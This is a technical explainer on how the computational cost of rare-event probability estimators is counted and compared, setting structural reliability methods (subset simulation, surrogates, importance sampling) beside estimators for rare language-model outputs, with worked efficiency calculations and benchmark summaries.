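# Counting the computational cost of rare-event estimators: performance-function calls, forward passes, gradients and FLOPs

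## Background: two fields that estimate very small probabilities

Rare-event estimation is the part of computational statistics that deals with events so improbable that simple repetition would almost never produce one. Engineers use it to estimate how often a bridge, a building or an aircraft will fail under random loads. More recently, AI safety researchers have used it to estimate how often a language model will produce a specified output. The two fields share most of their mathematics and several of their algorithms. Both also tend to report computational cost as the number of times a method ran a compute-intensive model (a structural simulation in engineering, a neural network in AI safety) before it returned an estimate.

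### The failure of a structure

In the standard notation, which Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret (2021), in *Active learning for structural reliability*, set out, a vector X of random numbers stands for everything uncertain about a system: material strength, manufacturing tolerances, the loads it will carry. A function g takes one particular vector x and returns a single number. If the number is zero or negative the system fails under those conditions, and if it is positive the system survives. Engineers call g the limit-state function, or the performance function. The failure probability is

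P(g(X) ≤ 0),

which is the share of the distribution of X that lies in the failing region. Some authors turn the sign round. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, counts a building as failed when g, for example the displacement of its roof, exceeds a critical value. Subtracting the displacement from the critical value gives a function that goes negative at failure, so the two conventions describe the same problem.

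Engineers cannot write g as a formula for a real building, so they compute it with the finite element method, which divides the structure into many small pieces and solves the equations for how the pieces move together. Each evaluation of g at one x is a call, and a call can be slow. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, describe a building in a future earthquake. The input is the whole ground motion, with fresh random numbers at every time step, and a call simulates the building's response from the first step to the last. Inputs with about a thousand entries are not unusual, according to Zuev. This rules out integrating over a grid, because a grid with n points along each of d dimensions has n^d points, and each point requires a call. Engineers have studied failure probabilities from about 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁹.

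### An unlikely next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token as a candidate for the next position. If the user always picks the token with the highest logit, the model is a deterministic function M that maps an input to one output token.

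Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, posed the estimation problem for this case. Fix a distribution D over inputs and choose one token t as the target. The task is to estimate

P(M(x) = t), with x drawn from D.

This problem has the same form as the engineers' problem. Let g(x) be the highest logit among all the other tokens minus the logit of t. Ignoring ties, g(x) ≤ 0 exactly when t has the highest logit, so the probability is P(g(X) ≤ 0). *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses the same margin, with the opposite sign, as the score that guides its estimator.

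The two fields differ in their inputs and in the functions they evaluate. Engineering inputs are mostly continuous, so an algorithm can change an earthquake slightly and see whether the building comes closer to failing. Tokens are discrete, so swapping one word for another is never a small step. However, a researcher with access to a neural network can read its intermediate values and compute its gradients, while most of the engineering methods described below use only the value of g.

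A single unlikely token is harmless, but it stands in for more serious failures. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where Wu and Hilton did the work, generalizes the problem by replacing "the output is t" with any yes-or-no property of the output that a program can check, such as whether an action would cause large-scale harm. A widely used model receives far more inputs than anyone can test beforehand, so a failure too rare to show up in testing may still happen. A change in the inputs can also make that failure much more common. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives this possible change in inputs as the main reason for caring about such tiny probabilities.

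In all of this work, the randomness is in the input. A related problem fixes the prompt and samples the model's tokens, so the output is random instead. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem, where one sample is a whole generated response.

A forward pass is one run of the network on an input, from the tokens to the logits. In the single-token problem, a call is one forward pass. A backward pass follows a forward pass and goes back through the same layers to compute a gradient, the rate at which an output such as the logit of t changes as each input value changes. For tokens, the gradient gives only a linear approximation of a swap's effect, but some estimators use it to decide which swaps to try. A FLOP is one floating-point addition or multiplication, and FLOPs means a number of operations, not operations per second. Multiplying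 two lists of 512 numbers entry by entry and adding the results takes 512 multiplications and 511 additions, or 1,023 FLOPs. A forward pass consists mostly of a very large number of these calculations.

### What plain Monte Carlo costs

The simplest estimator in both fields is plain Monte Carlo: draw N inputs independently, make one call for each, and report the fraction that fail. Its accuracy follows in a few lines. Let p be the true probability, and let Iᵢ equal 1 if the i-th input fails and 0 otherwise. The mean of Iᵢ is p. Because 0 and 1 are their own squares, the mean of Iᵢ² is also p, so the variance of Iᵢ is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging N independent draws divides the variance by N. The relative error is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by p:

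relative error = √(p(1 − p)/N) / p = √((1 − p)/(Np)).

Engineers call this ratio the coefficient of variation. When p is small, it is very nearly 1/√(Np), where Np is the expected number of failures among the N samples. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 expected failures, or about 100/p samples.

For p = 10⁻⁴, that means a million calls, which is Zuev's example. For p = 10⁻⁶, it means 10⁸ calls, which would take a little over three years at one second per call. For p = 10⁻⁹, Yang and colleagues give a figure of about 10¹¹ generated responses.

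The formula does not depend on the number of dimensions or the shape of the failure region. Beck and Zuev point out that even a fractal region would make no difference. Plain Monte Carlo is therefore very robust, and people still use it to check other methods when it requires too much computation for routine work.

### Three ways to make fewer calls

Importance sampling draws the inputs from a different distribution, q, under which failures are common. It weights each failure by the input's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under q. The weighted estimate is correct on average, provided q can produce every failing input that the original distribution can. The ideal q is the original distribution restricted to the failures. Every weight would then equal the failure probability p, so a single sample would give the exact answer, but computing this q requires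 already knowing p. Beck and Zuev warn that with a badly chosen q, the sampler may find no failures, or the weights may vary so widely that the estimate is very poor.

Subset simulation, as engineers call splitting a rare event into successively rarer levels, replaces one tiny probability with a product of moderate ones. Zuev explains it with coins: m heads in a row has probability 1/2^m, but each further head, given the ones before it, has probability 1/2. For a structure, the algorithm draws a first batch of inputs and keeps the tenth that come closest to failure. From these it runs Markov chains, random walks that propose small changes to an input and reject any that fall short of the level already reached, until the batch is full again. It then keeps the best tenth of the new batch and repeats the process. Six levels of one tenth each reach 10⁻⁶. With 1,000 inputs per level, 100 of them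 carried over each time, this takes 5,500 calls (own calculation), against 10⁸ for plain Monte Carlo at 10% relative error. The two figures do not correspond to the same accuracy, because neighbouring steps of a chain resemble each other and carry less information than independent draws. Each call also still requires a full structural analysis. The version in *Reliability-based Topology Optimization using Large Deviation Theory* (2026), for example, solves the structure's equations for its displacements at each sampled input before it evaluates g.

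Even so, Moustapha and colleagues say such simulation methods need roughly 10³ to 10⁴ model runs, which is too many when one run is slow. They study surrogates, which are fast approximations fitted to a limited number of calls to g and then used in its place. The usual procedure fits a surrogate to some tens of calls, estimates the failure probability on it, adds a call to g at the input where it would help most, and repeats until the estimate settles. Only the sign of g decides whether an input fails, so the surrogate has to be accurate near the boundary where g crosses zero but can be quite wrong elsewhere.

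### The Wu and Hilton benchmark

Wu and Hilton tested their estimators on three small transformers (the standard architecture for language models), with one, two and four layers. All three represent each token position by 512 numbers and have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The tests used eight input distributions, with lengths from 21 to 34 tokens. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, another produces Python tokens that end in a colon, and another produces the words "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by a run of capital letters and punctuation. Every distribution draws the token at each position independently of the others, so the "English" inputs are real words in no sensible order. The Alignment Research Center calls this independence a main limitation of the experiments. One of the estimators is defined only for independent positions, and another is much easier to implement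 with them.

To get reference values, Wu and Hilton ran plain Monte Carlo with 2³² samples, about 4.3 billion, for each distribution. For each model and distribution, they chose 256 target tokens at random from those with reference probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The hexadecimal distribution had too few such tokens on two models, supplying only 159 targets on the two-layer model and 135 on the four-layer one, so the whole benchmark has 5,926 targets (own calculation). The formula for relative error applies to the reference values too. A token with probability 10⁻⁵ should appear about 43,000 times, which gives an error of about 0.5%, but one with probability 10⁻⁹ should appear only about four times, which gives an error of 48% and makes the rarest reference values rough (own calculation from the published sample count).

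Each estimator, whether it used importance sampling or extrapolated from the model's internal activations, then had a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. According to Alignment Research Center, naive sampling with this budget would almost never give an estimate above zero. That is right for most of the range. The chance that 65,536 random inputs contain at least one hit is about one in 15,000 for a target probability of 10⁻⁹ and 6% for 10⁻⁶, but it rises to 48% (own calculation) for 10⁻⁵, the top of the range.

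Work from 2026 still uses this setting. Parulekar and Liu reuse the three models, the eight distributions and the reference values to test a new splitting method that moves through the network's activations instead of its input text. *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, by Cao, Betancourt and colleagues, starts from one of the original importance samplers, keeps the budget of 2¹⁶ calls, and adds GPT-2, an older and larger OpenAI model.

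Sources agree more on the size of that budget than on its unit. The benchmark paper gives it in "model calls", the accompanying post in "forward passes", and Hilton's later talk as roughly 100,000 forward passes. The difference hardly matters for plain sampling, where each call is a forward pass. But Cao and colleagues note that every step proposed by the sampler they started from takes a backward pass as well as a forward one, and they report their own improvement as a reduction in runtime, 16.4% on the one-layer model. Other methods reuse one batch of samples for many targets, or do most of their computation before drawing the first sample that counts.

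Yang and colleagues train a modified copy of the language model to serve as q, and their results show how much the choice of what to count can matter. For one event with a probability of about 0.0026, their method reaches the required accuracy with 96 samples, while plain Monte Carlo takes 1,156. Once they include training, however, their method uses about 59 times as much computation as plain Monte Carlo. For a much rarer event, with a probability of 1.25 × 10⁻⁶, their method needs 2,090 times fewer samples and, with training included, 35 times less computation. "The same budget" is therefore ambiguous when the methods being compared do different kinds of work.

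## Combining error and cost in one measure

Simulation researchers usually multiply variance by work to compare methods whose samples differ in both. The rule comes from J. M. Hammersley and D. C. Handscomb, who proposed in 1964 that a Monte Carlo method's efficiency is inversely proportional to its sampling variance times the work spent on the estimate. Halving either the variance or the work therefore doubles the efficiency.

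Glynn and Whitt (1992), in *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Simulation Estimators*, justified Hammersley and Handscomb's rule with a decision problem in which someone bears the cost of computing an estimate and then of acting on it. They define efficiency for a given computing budget as the reciprocal of the total expected cost. They concede that one can rarely calculate this for a particular budget, so they study the limit as the budget grows, where their theorem supports the rule and extends it. The rule can fail when the budget allows only a few samples.

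### The comparison rule

Suppose method A has variance σ_A² per sample and costs c_A per sample, in any unit. A budget C buys C/c_A samples, and their average has variance

σ_A² / (C/c_A) = σ_A²·c_A / C.

The same holds for method B. If both methods are unbiased, meaning correct on average, variance is their whole error, and the factor 1/C drops out of the comparison. At a large budget, A is more accurate than B when

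σ_A²·c_A < σ_B²·c_B.

Haugh (2017), in *Simulation Efficiency and an Introduction to Variance Reduction Methods*, derives the same inequality by instead fixing the width of the confidence interval and working out how much effort each method needs to achieve it. For unbiased methods, then, comparing errors at equal computational cost is equivalent to comparing computational costs at equal error.

The costs affect the ranking of the two estimators only through the ratio of c_A to c_B. Converting seconds to hours leaves the ranking unchanged because it multiplies both costs by the same factor. Converting calls to forward passes can change the ranking, since a call that includes a gradient counts as more passes than a call that doesn't.

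A method must always draw at least one whole sample. *On the effective dimension and multilevel Monte Carlo* (2021) adds the cost of one sample to the cost that the rule predicts, and proves that the true expected cost is between half that sum and the full sum. For a budget of thousands of samples, the added one is negligible.

### Relative error with the work included

A variance of 10⁻¹⁴ is excellent when the probability p is 10⁻³ but useless when p is 10⁻⁹, so variance has to be judged relative to p. Dividing the variance per sample, σ², by p² gives the relative variance, r = σ²/p², which is the square of the relative error of a single sample. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) calls the product of r and the cost per sample the work-normalized squared relative error.

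Reaching a relative error δ takes r/δ² samples, or r·c/δ² units of computation. The product r·c is therefore the computation needed for an estimate with 100% relative error, and reaching 10% takes a hundred times as much. For plain Monte Carlo, r is very nearly 1/p and c is one call.

*Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation* (Blanchet, Glynn and colleagues, 2007) gives an example of what goes wrong when a measure of error ignores computation. Theorists prefer estimators with bounded relative error, meaning that r stays below a fixed ceiling however rare the event becomes. Suppose an estimator's relative variance grows like 1/ε, where ε shrinks as the event gets rarer, so that r has no ceiling. If one "sample" is redefined as the average of 1/ε independent copies of the old one, its relative variance is about 1 for every ε, and the estimator now has bounded relative error.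 But each new sample takes 1/ε times as much computation as an old one, so the product r·c is unchanged and the estimator is no more efficient.

Plain Monte Carlo draws can also be grouped this way. At p = 10⁻⁶, if the average of a million draws counts as one sample, that sample has a relative variance of 1 and takes a million calls. *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting* (2022) judges splitting methods by relative variance times average cost, on a logarithmic scale. One stated reason is that averaging over more independent runs leaves this measure unchanged.

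The correction can also help an estimator. Blanchet and colleagues cite a case in which the relative variance grows like 1/ε while the time per sample shrinks in proportion to ε. That estimator fails when judged by relative error alone but passes once the work is included.

A longer paper with the same title, by L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues, describes multiplying variance by expected cost as standard practice but adds two warnings. First, if the cost per sample is random and a few samples take enormously long, the expected cost can be misleading, and a fixed budget may run out before even one sample finishes. This hardly matters for single forward passes on inputs of similar length, but it could matter when a sample is a whole generated response. Second, the variances usually have to be estimated from the same simulation runs as the probabilities. For rare events, the relative variance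 is often harder to estimate than the probability, so measuring the ratio of two methods' efficiencies can take a huge number of runs.

### The effort of finding every failure region

Measured variances are least trustworthy when failures occur in several separate regions of the input space. The standard importance-sampling method looks for the most likely failing input in each important region, called a dominating point, and draws samples from a mixture of distributions, one centred on each point. If the method misses a region, a sample will very occasionally land there anyway and receive an enormous weight, which can make the variance extremely large.

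Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, argue that this standard is too strict. With a moderate number of samples, probably none lands in the missed region, and the estimate is still close to the truth if that region contributes little to the probability. They propose judging an estimator by how likely its estimate is to fall within a given relative distance of the true value, using a number of samples that grows only moderately as the event gets rarer.

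Bai and colleagues were motivated by how long it takes to search for dominating points. They trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits, with 784 input pixels and two hidden layers of 20 neurons, and estimated the probability that random noise would make it misclassify a given image. Finding each dominating point required solving an optimization problem. The first 100 took a week, and they stopped there without knowing how many remained. The estimates were nearly the same whether they used one point or 41, and the confidence intervals tended to widen as they added points.

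Leaving points out made the confidence intervals less reliable. In a separate test at four noise levels, nominal 95% intervals based on one point contained the reference value only about 88% of the time at three of the levels, compared with 93 to 95% for intervals based on 100 points.

Bai and colleagues also give an example in which the shortcut fails. A normally distributed input causes failure if it is more than 4 standard deviations above its mean or more than 4.04 below it. An importance sampler centred on the upper threshold is 8.04 standard deviations from the lower one, so each sample has a chance of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ of landing beyond it. A run of 1,000 samples almost certainly misses the lower region, and its estimate is about 46% too low.

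Neither the estimated nor the true variance is a useful guide here. The samples that hit the upper region agree well with one another, so the run would typically show a relative error of about 7%, and the sampler would look several thousand times better than plain Monte Carlo. Its true relative variance is about 10¹⁵ per sample, against about 17,000 for plain Monte Carlo (own calculations), so the comparison rule would rank it far below plain Monte Carlo. The user gets an estimate slightly above half the true value, which may be good enough if only the order of magnitude matters. More samples would not help at any feasible budget.

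Whether a week of searching is worthwhile depends on what else could be done in that time. At the highest noise level for which Bai and colleagues report a reference value, the probability of a misreading was 1.17 × 10⁻⁵, so plain Monte Carlo needs about 8.5 million runs of the network for a 10% relative error (own calculation). The network is so small that they made 10¹⁰ plain runs for their reference values, over a thousand times as many. The search would be hard to justify at that noise level, but becomes easier to justify as misreadings become rarer.

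### The full cost formula

The search happens before the first sample, so it does not appear in c, and the product r·c leaves it out. A complete account of what it costs to estimate T probabilities, with n samples for each, is

total = tuning + shared cost + T × (set-up per target + n × c).

Tuning means choosing a method's settings, such as the number of levels in subset simulation. Shared cost is work done once for all targets. Set-up per target includes searching for dominating points, or training a new sampler for one event, as in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. The comparison rule covers only the last term, n × c.

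As T grows, tuning and shared cost matter less and less per target, but set-up does not, because every new target incurs it again. Set-up matters less when the user wants more accuracy. Since n = r/δ², a method A with set-up cost u per target beats a method B that has no set-up, leaving aside tuning and shared cost, when

u < (r_B·c_B − r_A·c_A)/δ².

Lowering the target relative error from 50% to 10% multiplies the right-hand side by 25, so a long search can be worthwhile for a precise estimate even when it isn't for a rough one.

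### When the unit changes the winner

For a target probability of p = 10⁻⁶, plain Monte Carlo has a relative variance of about a million per sample. An importance sampler with a relative variance of 20 is 50,000 times better per sample. If each of its samples also needs a gradient, and the backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, then each sample takes as much compute as three forward passes. Ignoring set-up, the advantage for equal compute falls to 1,000,000/(20 × 3), or about 16,700.

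A weaker importance sampler might only halve the relative variance, to 500,000. It would then need half as many samples as plain Monte Carlo for the same accuracy, but at three passes per sample it would use 1.5 times as many passes in total.

| Method | Relative variance per sample | Passes per sample | Product | Passes for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 100 million |
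| Strong importance sampler | 20 | 3 | 60 | 6,000 |
| Weak importance sampler | 500,000 | 3 | 1,500,000 | 150 million |

All the figures in the table are our own calculations for hypothetical samplers. The strong sampler wins whether one counts samples or passes, even if a gradient took as much computation as a thousand passes. The weak sampler wins if one counts samples but loses if one counts passes. It would break even at two passes per sample.

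The choice of unit generally matters when a method's advantage per sample is smaller than the disagreement between units. If a sample from method A is counted the same as one from B in one unit, but as three times as much in another, the winner depends on the unit only when A's advantage per sample is between a factor of 1 and 3. Rare-event methods often beat plain Monte Carlo by factors of thousands, and no plausible way of counting gradients would reverse that. Comparisons between two good methods are more sensitive to the unit. For instance, Cao and colleagues report a 16.4% saving in runtime over an earlier importance sampler, which is much smaller than the difference between one pass and three.

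### Biased estimators and the crossover budget

Some estimators have a bias b, an average error that no number of samples will remove. This happens when a surrogate misplaces the boundary between safe and failing inputs, or when a method extrapolates from a fitted curve of the wrong shape. People accept bias because it can greatly reduce variance. *Patterns of Scalable Bayesian Inference* (2016) makes this case for large data sets, where the computation is so heavy that variance may dominate the error at any realistic budget.

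The usual measure of total error is the mean squared error, which equals the squared bias plus the variance. Write s for σ²·c, the product that *Multilevel Richardson-Romberg extrapolation* (2014) calls a method's effort. At budget C, the mean squared error is

b² + s/C.

Let A be biased and B unbiased. A's error is b_A² + s_A/C and B's is s_B/C. Setting them equal and multiplying by C gives b_A²·C + s_A = s_B, so the two methods are equally accurate at

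C* = (s_B − s_A)/b_A².

If s_B is no larger than s_A, the unbiased method, B, is better at every budget. Otherwise, A is better at budgets below C* and B is better above it. Dividing b by p, and s_A and s_B by p², expresses the errors relative to p and leaves C* unchanged.

Suppose A has a relative bias of 30% and a relative s of 60, and B is plain Monte Carlo at p = 10⁻⁶. Then C* is about 11 million calls (own calculations throughout this example). At the benchmark budget of 65,536 calls, the relative error is 30% for A and about 390% for B. At 100 million calls, it is still 30% for A but has fallen to 10% for B. C* also depends on the target probability. With the same relative bias, it is about 1.1 million calls for a probability of 10⁻⁵ and 11 billion for 10⁻⁹.

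The crossover comes much sooner against a better rival. If B is an unbiased importance sampler with a relative s of 60, and A has the same 30% bias but a relative s of 6, B overtakes A after 600 passes. A comparison at 100 passes would favour A, but one at 65,536 would favour B by a factor of ten.

A single matched budget can therefore mislead, even if the researchers have counted the budget perfectly. It shows one point on each method's error curve but not how steep the curves are. If A's 30% error were all variance, ten times the budget would bring it down to about 9.5%. If it is all bias, the extra budget buys nothing, and one biased estimator on the language-model benchmark does stop improving in this way. Running each method at two budgets, C₁ and C₂, is enough to tell the cases apart in principle. If the mean squared errors are e₁² and e₂², then

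s = (e₁² − e₂²)/(1/C₁ − 1/C₂),

and subtracting s/C₁ from e₁² leaves b². In practice both errors are noisy, so more than two budgets would be better.

When estimators are biased, the comparison also depends on whether one compares their errors for equal computation or their computation for equal error. A method with a 30% bias cannot reach a relative error of 10% however much computation it uses, but it may need by far the least computation if a 40% error is acceptable.

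Whether a crossover exists can depend on the unit of computation. Suppose a biased method that uses no gradients has a relative variance of 30 per sample and a bias of 10%, and an unbiased method that uses gradients has a relative variance of 20 per sample. Counted in samples, the unbiased method has the lower error at every budget. If each of its samples takes three passes and each of the biased method's takes one, the unbiased method's s (variance times cost per sample) rises from 20 to 60, and the biased method has the lower error at any budget below 3,000 passes (own calculation).

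Running many copies in parallel can shorten elapsed time without reducing total cost. *When are Unbiased Monte Carlo Estimators More Preferable than Biased Ones?* (2024) compares unbiased and biased methods on both measures, at the same limit on mean squared error. Averaging the results from m processors divides the variance by m but does not change the bias. An unbiased method can therefore use extra processors to finish sooner, but a biased method has to reduce its bias within each run, which extra processors do not speed up.

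The formula for C* treats b as fixed, but some methods can reduce their bias by using more computation per sample. Fox and Glynn (1989), in *Replication Schemes for Limiting Expectations*, show that several natural ways of doing this converge more slowly than ordinary Monte Carlo, although for some important examples they find alternatives that converge at the usual rate. Some iterative calculations can be made unbiased by stopping after a random number of steps and adjusting the result. *A general method for debiasing a Monte Carlo estimator* (2010) reports that, when errors shrink by a constant factor at each step, this requires in the worst case about three times the sample size for the same mean squared error.

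## Counting calls to the limit-state function

Papers on structural reliability usually report the computational cost of a method as the number of calls it made to the limit-state function g. In *REAK*, Wang and Shafieezadeh (2020) define the best algorithm as the one that makes the fewest calls while keeping its error below a chosen threshold. *A Kriging-HDMR-based surrogate model with sample pool-free active learning strategy* (2025) still follows this convention. One of its results tables lists each method's mean number of calls, its estimated failure probability, and the error and coefficient of variation of that estimate, but no running times. The new method averaged about 733 calls with an error of 1.9%, while an older surrogate method averaged about 1,235 calls with an error of 9.7%.

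### Two ways to state accuracy

Some papers report the number of calls needed for a given relative error in the failure probability, often a few percent. Others use the reliability index β, which Wagner, Marelli and colleagues (2021), in *Rare event estimation using stochastic spectral embedding*, define as

β = −Φ⁻¹(P_f),

where P_f is the failure probability and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A normal variable therefore falls more than β standard deviations below its mean with probability P_f. A failure probability of 3.1 × 10⁻² corresponds to a β of 1.86, and one of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to a β of 5.15.

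Because β changes slowly as the probability shrinks, a small error in β can mean a large error in the probability. An estimate of β that is 5% too low makes failure look 23% more likely when the true β is 1.86, but almost four times as likely when it is 5.15 (own calculations). In Wagner and colleagues' results for the frame of a five-storey building, an earlier surrogate method made 450 calls and estimated β at 4.94, when the reference value was 4.67. That is an error of about 6%, but the method's failure probability, 3.9 × 10⁻⁷, was only about a quarter of the reference value.

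### The case for counting calls

Call counts measure computational cost best when each call is a long simulation and everything else is quick by comparison, as in the problems engineers most want to solve. *Data-Driven Surrogate Modeling Techniques to Predict the Effective Contact Area* (2025), a study of rough surfaces pressed together, used a training set of 15,878 simulated samples. On average, one run of the reference simulation took longer than training and evaluating one of the surrogates combined. Counting only the simulations would therefore have accounted for almost all of the computing time.

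The number of calls is also the same on any machine, whereas running time depends on the processor, the programming language and the quality of the code, so timings published ten years apart are hard to compare. An engineer whose own simulation takes two hours can multiply a published count by two hours to estimate the total running time. *COCO* (2016), which explains how a platform for benchmarking optimization algorithms assesses performance, also measures runtime in function evaluations and argues that no other available measure has a generic, meaningful and quantitative interpretation.

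Outsiders can also check a count without trusting the method's designers or reading their code, because whoever controls the function can log every call to it.

### A benchmark of 39 surrogate methods

Moustapha and colleagues used call counts to compare surrogate methods on 20 problems. The problems have between 2 and 100 random inputs and failure probabilities from about 3 × 10⁻² down to 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. Eighteen of the limit-state functions are formulas, and the other two use a finite-element model of a 172-bar transmission tower.

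They built each method from four interchangeable parts. The first is the surrogate. Kriging (Gaussian process regression) predicts g at a new input from its values at the inputs already evaluated, and gives each prediction μ(x) a standard deviation σ(x) to express its uncertainty. A polynomial chaos expansion instead fits a sum of polynomials, and PC-Kriging combines the two. The second part is the estimator that runs on the surrogate, which is plain Monte Carlo, importance sampling or subset simulation.

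The third part, the learning function, chooses the next input at which to call g. One popular learning function calculates U(x) = |μ(x)|/σ(x) for every candidate input and picks the input with the lowest value, where the sign of g is most in doubt. At U = 2, the Kriging model gives a 2.3% chance that the predicted sign is wrong. The last part, the stopping rule, ends the run when the bounds on β are narrow enough, when β has stopped changing, or when both are true. There were 18 combinations with Kriging, 18 with PC-Kriging and three with polynomial chaos, or 39 in total. AK-MCS, the best-known method in the field, has the same structure and uses Kriging, plain Monte Carlo and a stopping rule based on U.

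Every run began with 10 calls or two per input, whichever was greater, and could add at most 100 calls plus 10 per input. Moustapha and colleagues repeated each run 15 times, except on the 100-input problem, where they repeated each run 10 times. For comparison, they also ran importance sampling and subset simulation directly on g.

They scored the runs in three ways. The accuracy score was the relative error in β. The efficiency score was the number of calls, but any run with an error in β above 5% went to the bottom of the ranking, so that a method could not win by stopping too early. The combined score was

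Δ = (relative error in β) × (calls made) / (median calls for that problem).

No combination was best on every problem, and the overall winner depended on the score. PC-Kriging with subset simulation ranked first on both calls and accuracy, but with different learning functions and stopping rules. The version that led on calls stopped as soon as β was stable, and in 69% of runs it made at most twice the lowest number of calls achieved on the problem. The version that led on accuracy also required narrow bounds on β before stopping. Direct simulation ranked last on calls and on Δ. It ranked higher on accuracy, but more than half of the surrogate methods were more accurate.

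The combined score Δ uses the error itself, whereas the usual rule of multiplying variance by work uses the error squared. Plain sampling therefore scores worse the longer it runs, because four times as many calls only halve the error, which doubles the product of error and calls. This probably had little effect on this benchmark. As Moustapha and colleagues point out, the errors varied by orders of magnitude while the cap kept the numbers of calls fairly close together, so Δ depended mostly on accuracy.

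### The 2019 black-box challenge

Researchers who test their own method on a formula they know can explore the problem before they start counting calls. The Black-box Reliability Challenge's *Introduction* criticizes earlier comparisons for allowing this and for disclosing only final results. TNO, a Dutch research organization, ran the challenge from March to December 2019 and kept the limit-state functions hidden on a server. Participants ran their methods on their own computers, sent inputs to the server and received the values of g.

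The Black-box Reliability Challenge's *Challenge problems* page lists 16 component problems, each with a single limit-state function, and 11 system problems. In a system problem, each evaluation returned one value for each component and one for the whole system, but participants did not know how the organizers had combined the components. Each problem allowed at most 10,000 evaluations. With 10,000 evaluations, plain Monte Carlo reaches a relative error of 10% only if the failure probability is at least about 1% (own calculation).

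According to the Black-box Reliability Challenge's *Server interaction* page, the server recorded every input and the values it returned, and participants could look up how much of their budget they had used. They then submitted an estimate of β. The challenge's *Results* page plots these estimates against the number of evaluations and marks the reference values. Nobody recorded how much computation participants ran on their own machines between requests.

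Nine research groups took part in the challenge. Moustapha and colleagues report that their entry was the most accurate and the most efficient on 24 of the 27 problems. This is strong evidence for their method, since they did not know the functions. But the result is not independent of their own benchmark, because 11 of the benchmark's 20 problems have the same catalogue numbers as component problems in the challenge.

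### How free computation shaped the winning method

The winning entry used PC-Kriging, the learning function U and subset simulation with what Moustapha and colleagues call "overkill" settings. They drew 100,000 samples per level and kept the best quarter, instead of the usual 1,000 and the best tenth. To reach a probability of 10⁻⁷, the usual settings take seven levels and 6,400 evaluations, while the overkill settings take 12 levels and about 925,000 (own calculations). The method repeats the simulation each time it adds a limit-state call and refits the surrogate, so a run that adds 100 calls can evaluate the surrogate more than 90 million times. The official count excludes these surrogate evaluations.

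These settings are a good choice if calls take up almost all of the computing time. With so many samples, almost all of the random error disappears, leaving only the surrogate's error. Moustapha and colleagues acknowledge that the settings increase computing time, especially with Kriging, but expect the increase to be marginal compared with the time for a finite-element analysis. They also attribute the surrogate methods' better accuracy scores to the settings. When they ran subset simulation directly on g, they used only 1,000 samples per level, so part of the surrogates' lead in accuracy came from having a hundred times as many samples.

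Other researchers have used the idea. *Reliability analysis for data-driven noisy models using active learning* (2024) copies the overkill settings. *Probabilistic Assessment of Rare Transient Instability Events via Kriging-based Active Learning Framework* (2026), which estimates how likely a power grid is to become unstable, evaluates its surrogate at every iteration on a large pool of samples, for example 100,000.

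Wang and Shafieezadeh's results show how much of this work even a simple problem can involve. Their first test, the four-branch function, is the minimum of four short expressions in two variables and has a failure probability of about 4.5 × 10⁻³. Their method made 60 calls and AK-MCS made 125. The two methods shared a set of candidate inputs that grew to a million. After each call, they refitted the surrogate and used it to predict g at every candidate in the set so far. The paper's results tables give no run times. If one call to such a formula takes 5.5 microseconds, evaluating all million candidates directly takes 5.5 seconds (own calculation).

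The difference between 60 and 125 calls also depends on the accuracy required. The 60-call run had an error of 2.2%, and the 125-call run 0.07%. Wang and Shafieezadeh argue that the extra accuracy is not worth 65 more calls when engineers usually accept errors of 5%. They also ran each method 50 times with smaller candidate sets. With an error limit of 5%, their method made 36% fewer calls than AK-MCS on average, but with a limit of 1% it made only 12% fewer.

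The count can also omit other kinds of work. For a problem with 869 random inputs, Wagner and colleagues list 2,396 evaluations of g for a rival method and report 675 evaluations of the gradient of g in a footnote. A language-model method that stores the activations from one forward pass and reuses them for many targets makes no further calls.

### Fitting calls and correction calls

Dubourg, Deheeger and Sudret (2011), in *Metamodel-based importance sampling for structural reliability analysis*, make additional calls to g to remove the bias that a surrogate introduces. They first fit a Kriging surrogate and use it to calculate π(x), the probability under the surrogate that input x fails. Averaging π(x) over inputs from the original distribution gives a first estimate of the failure probability without calling g.

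They then draw new inputs with a probability density proportional to π(x) times the original density, so that most land where failure is plausible and the inputs themselves are relatively likely. They call g at each of these inputs and record 1/π(x) if it fails and 0 if it does not. They multiply the first estimate by the average of these numbers, called the correction factor, to get the final estimate. If the surrogate were perfect, every recorded number would be 1 and the correction would change nothing. The final estimate is correct on average even when the surrogate is imperfect.

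The total cost in calls is the sum of the fitting calls and the correction calls. Dubourg and colleagues tested the method on a formula whose number of inputs they could vary, with a target of 2% relative error for both their method and plain Monte Carlo:

| Inputs | Failure probability | Fitting calls | Correction calls | Total calls | Plain Monte Carlo calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 × 10⁻³ | 12 | 100 | 112 | 522,000 |
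| 50 | 1.9 × 10⁻³ | 300 | 1,500 | 1,800 | 1,100,000 |
| 100 | 1.7 × 10⁻³ | 600 | 2,100 | 2,700 | 1,450,000 |

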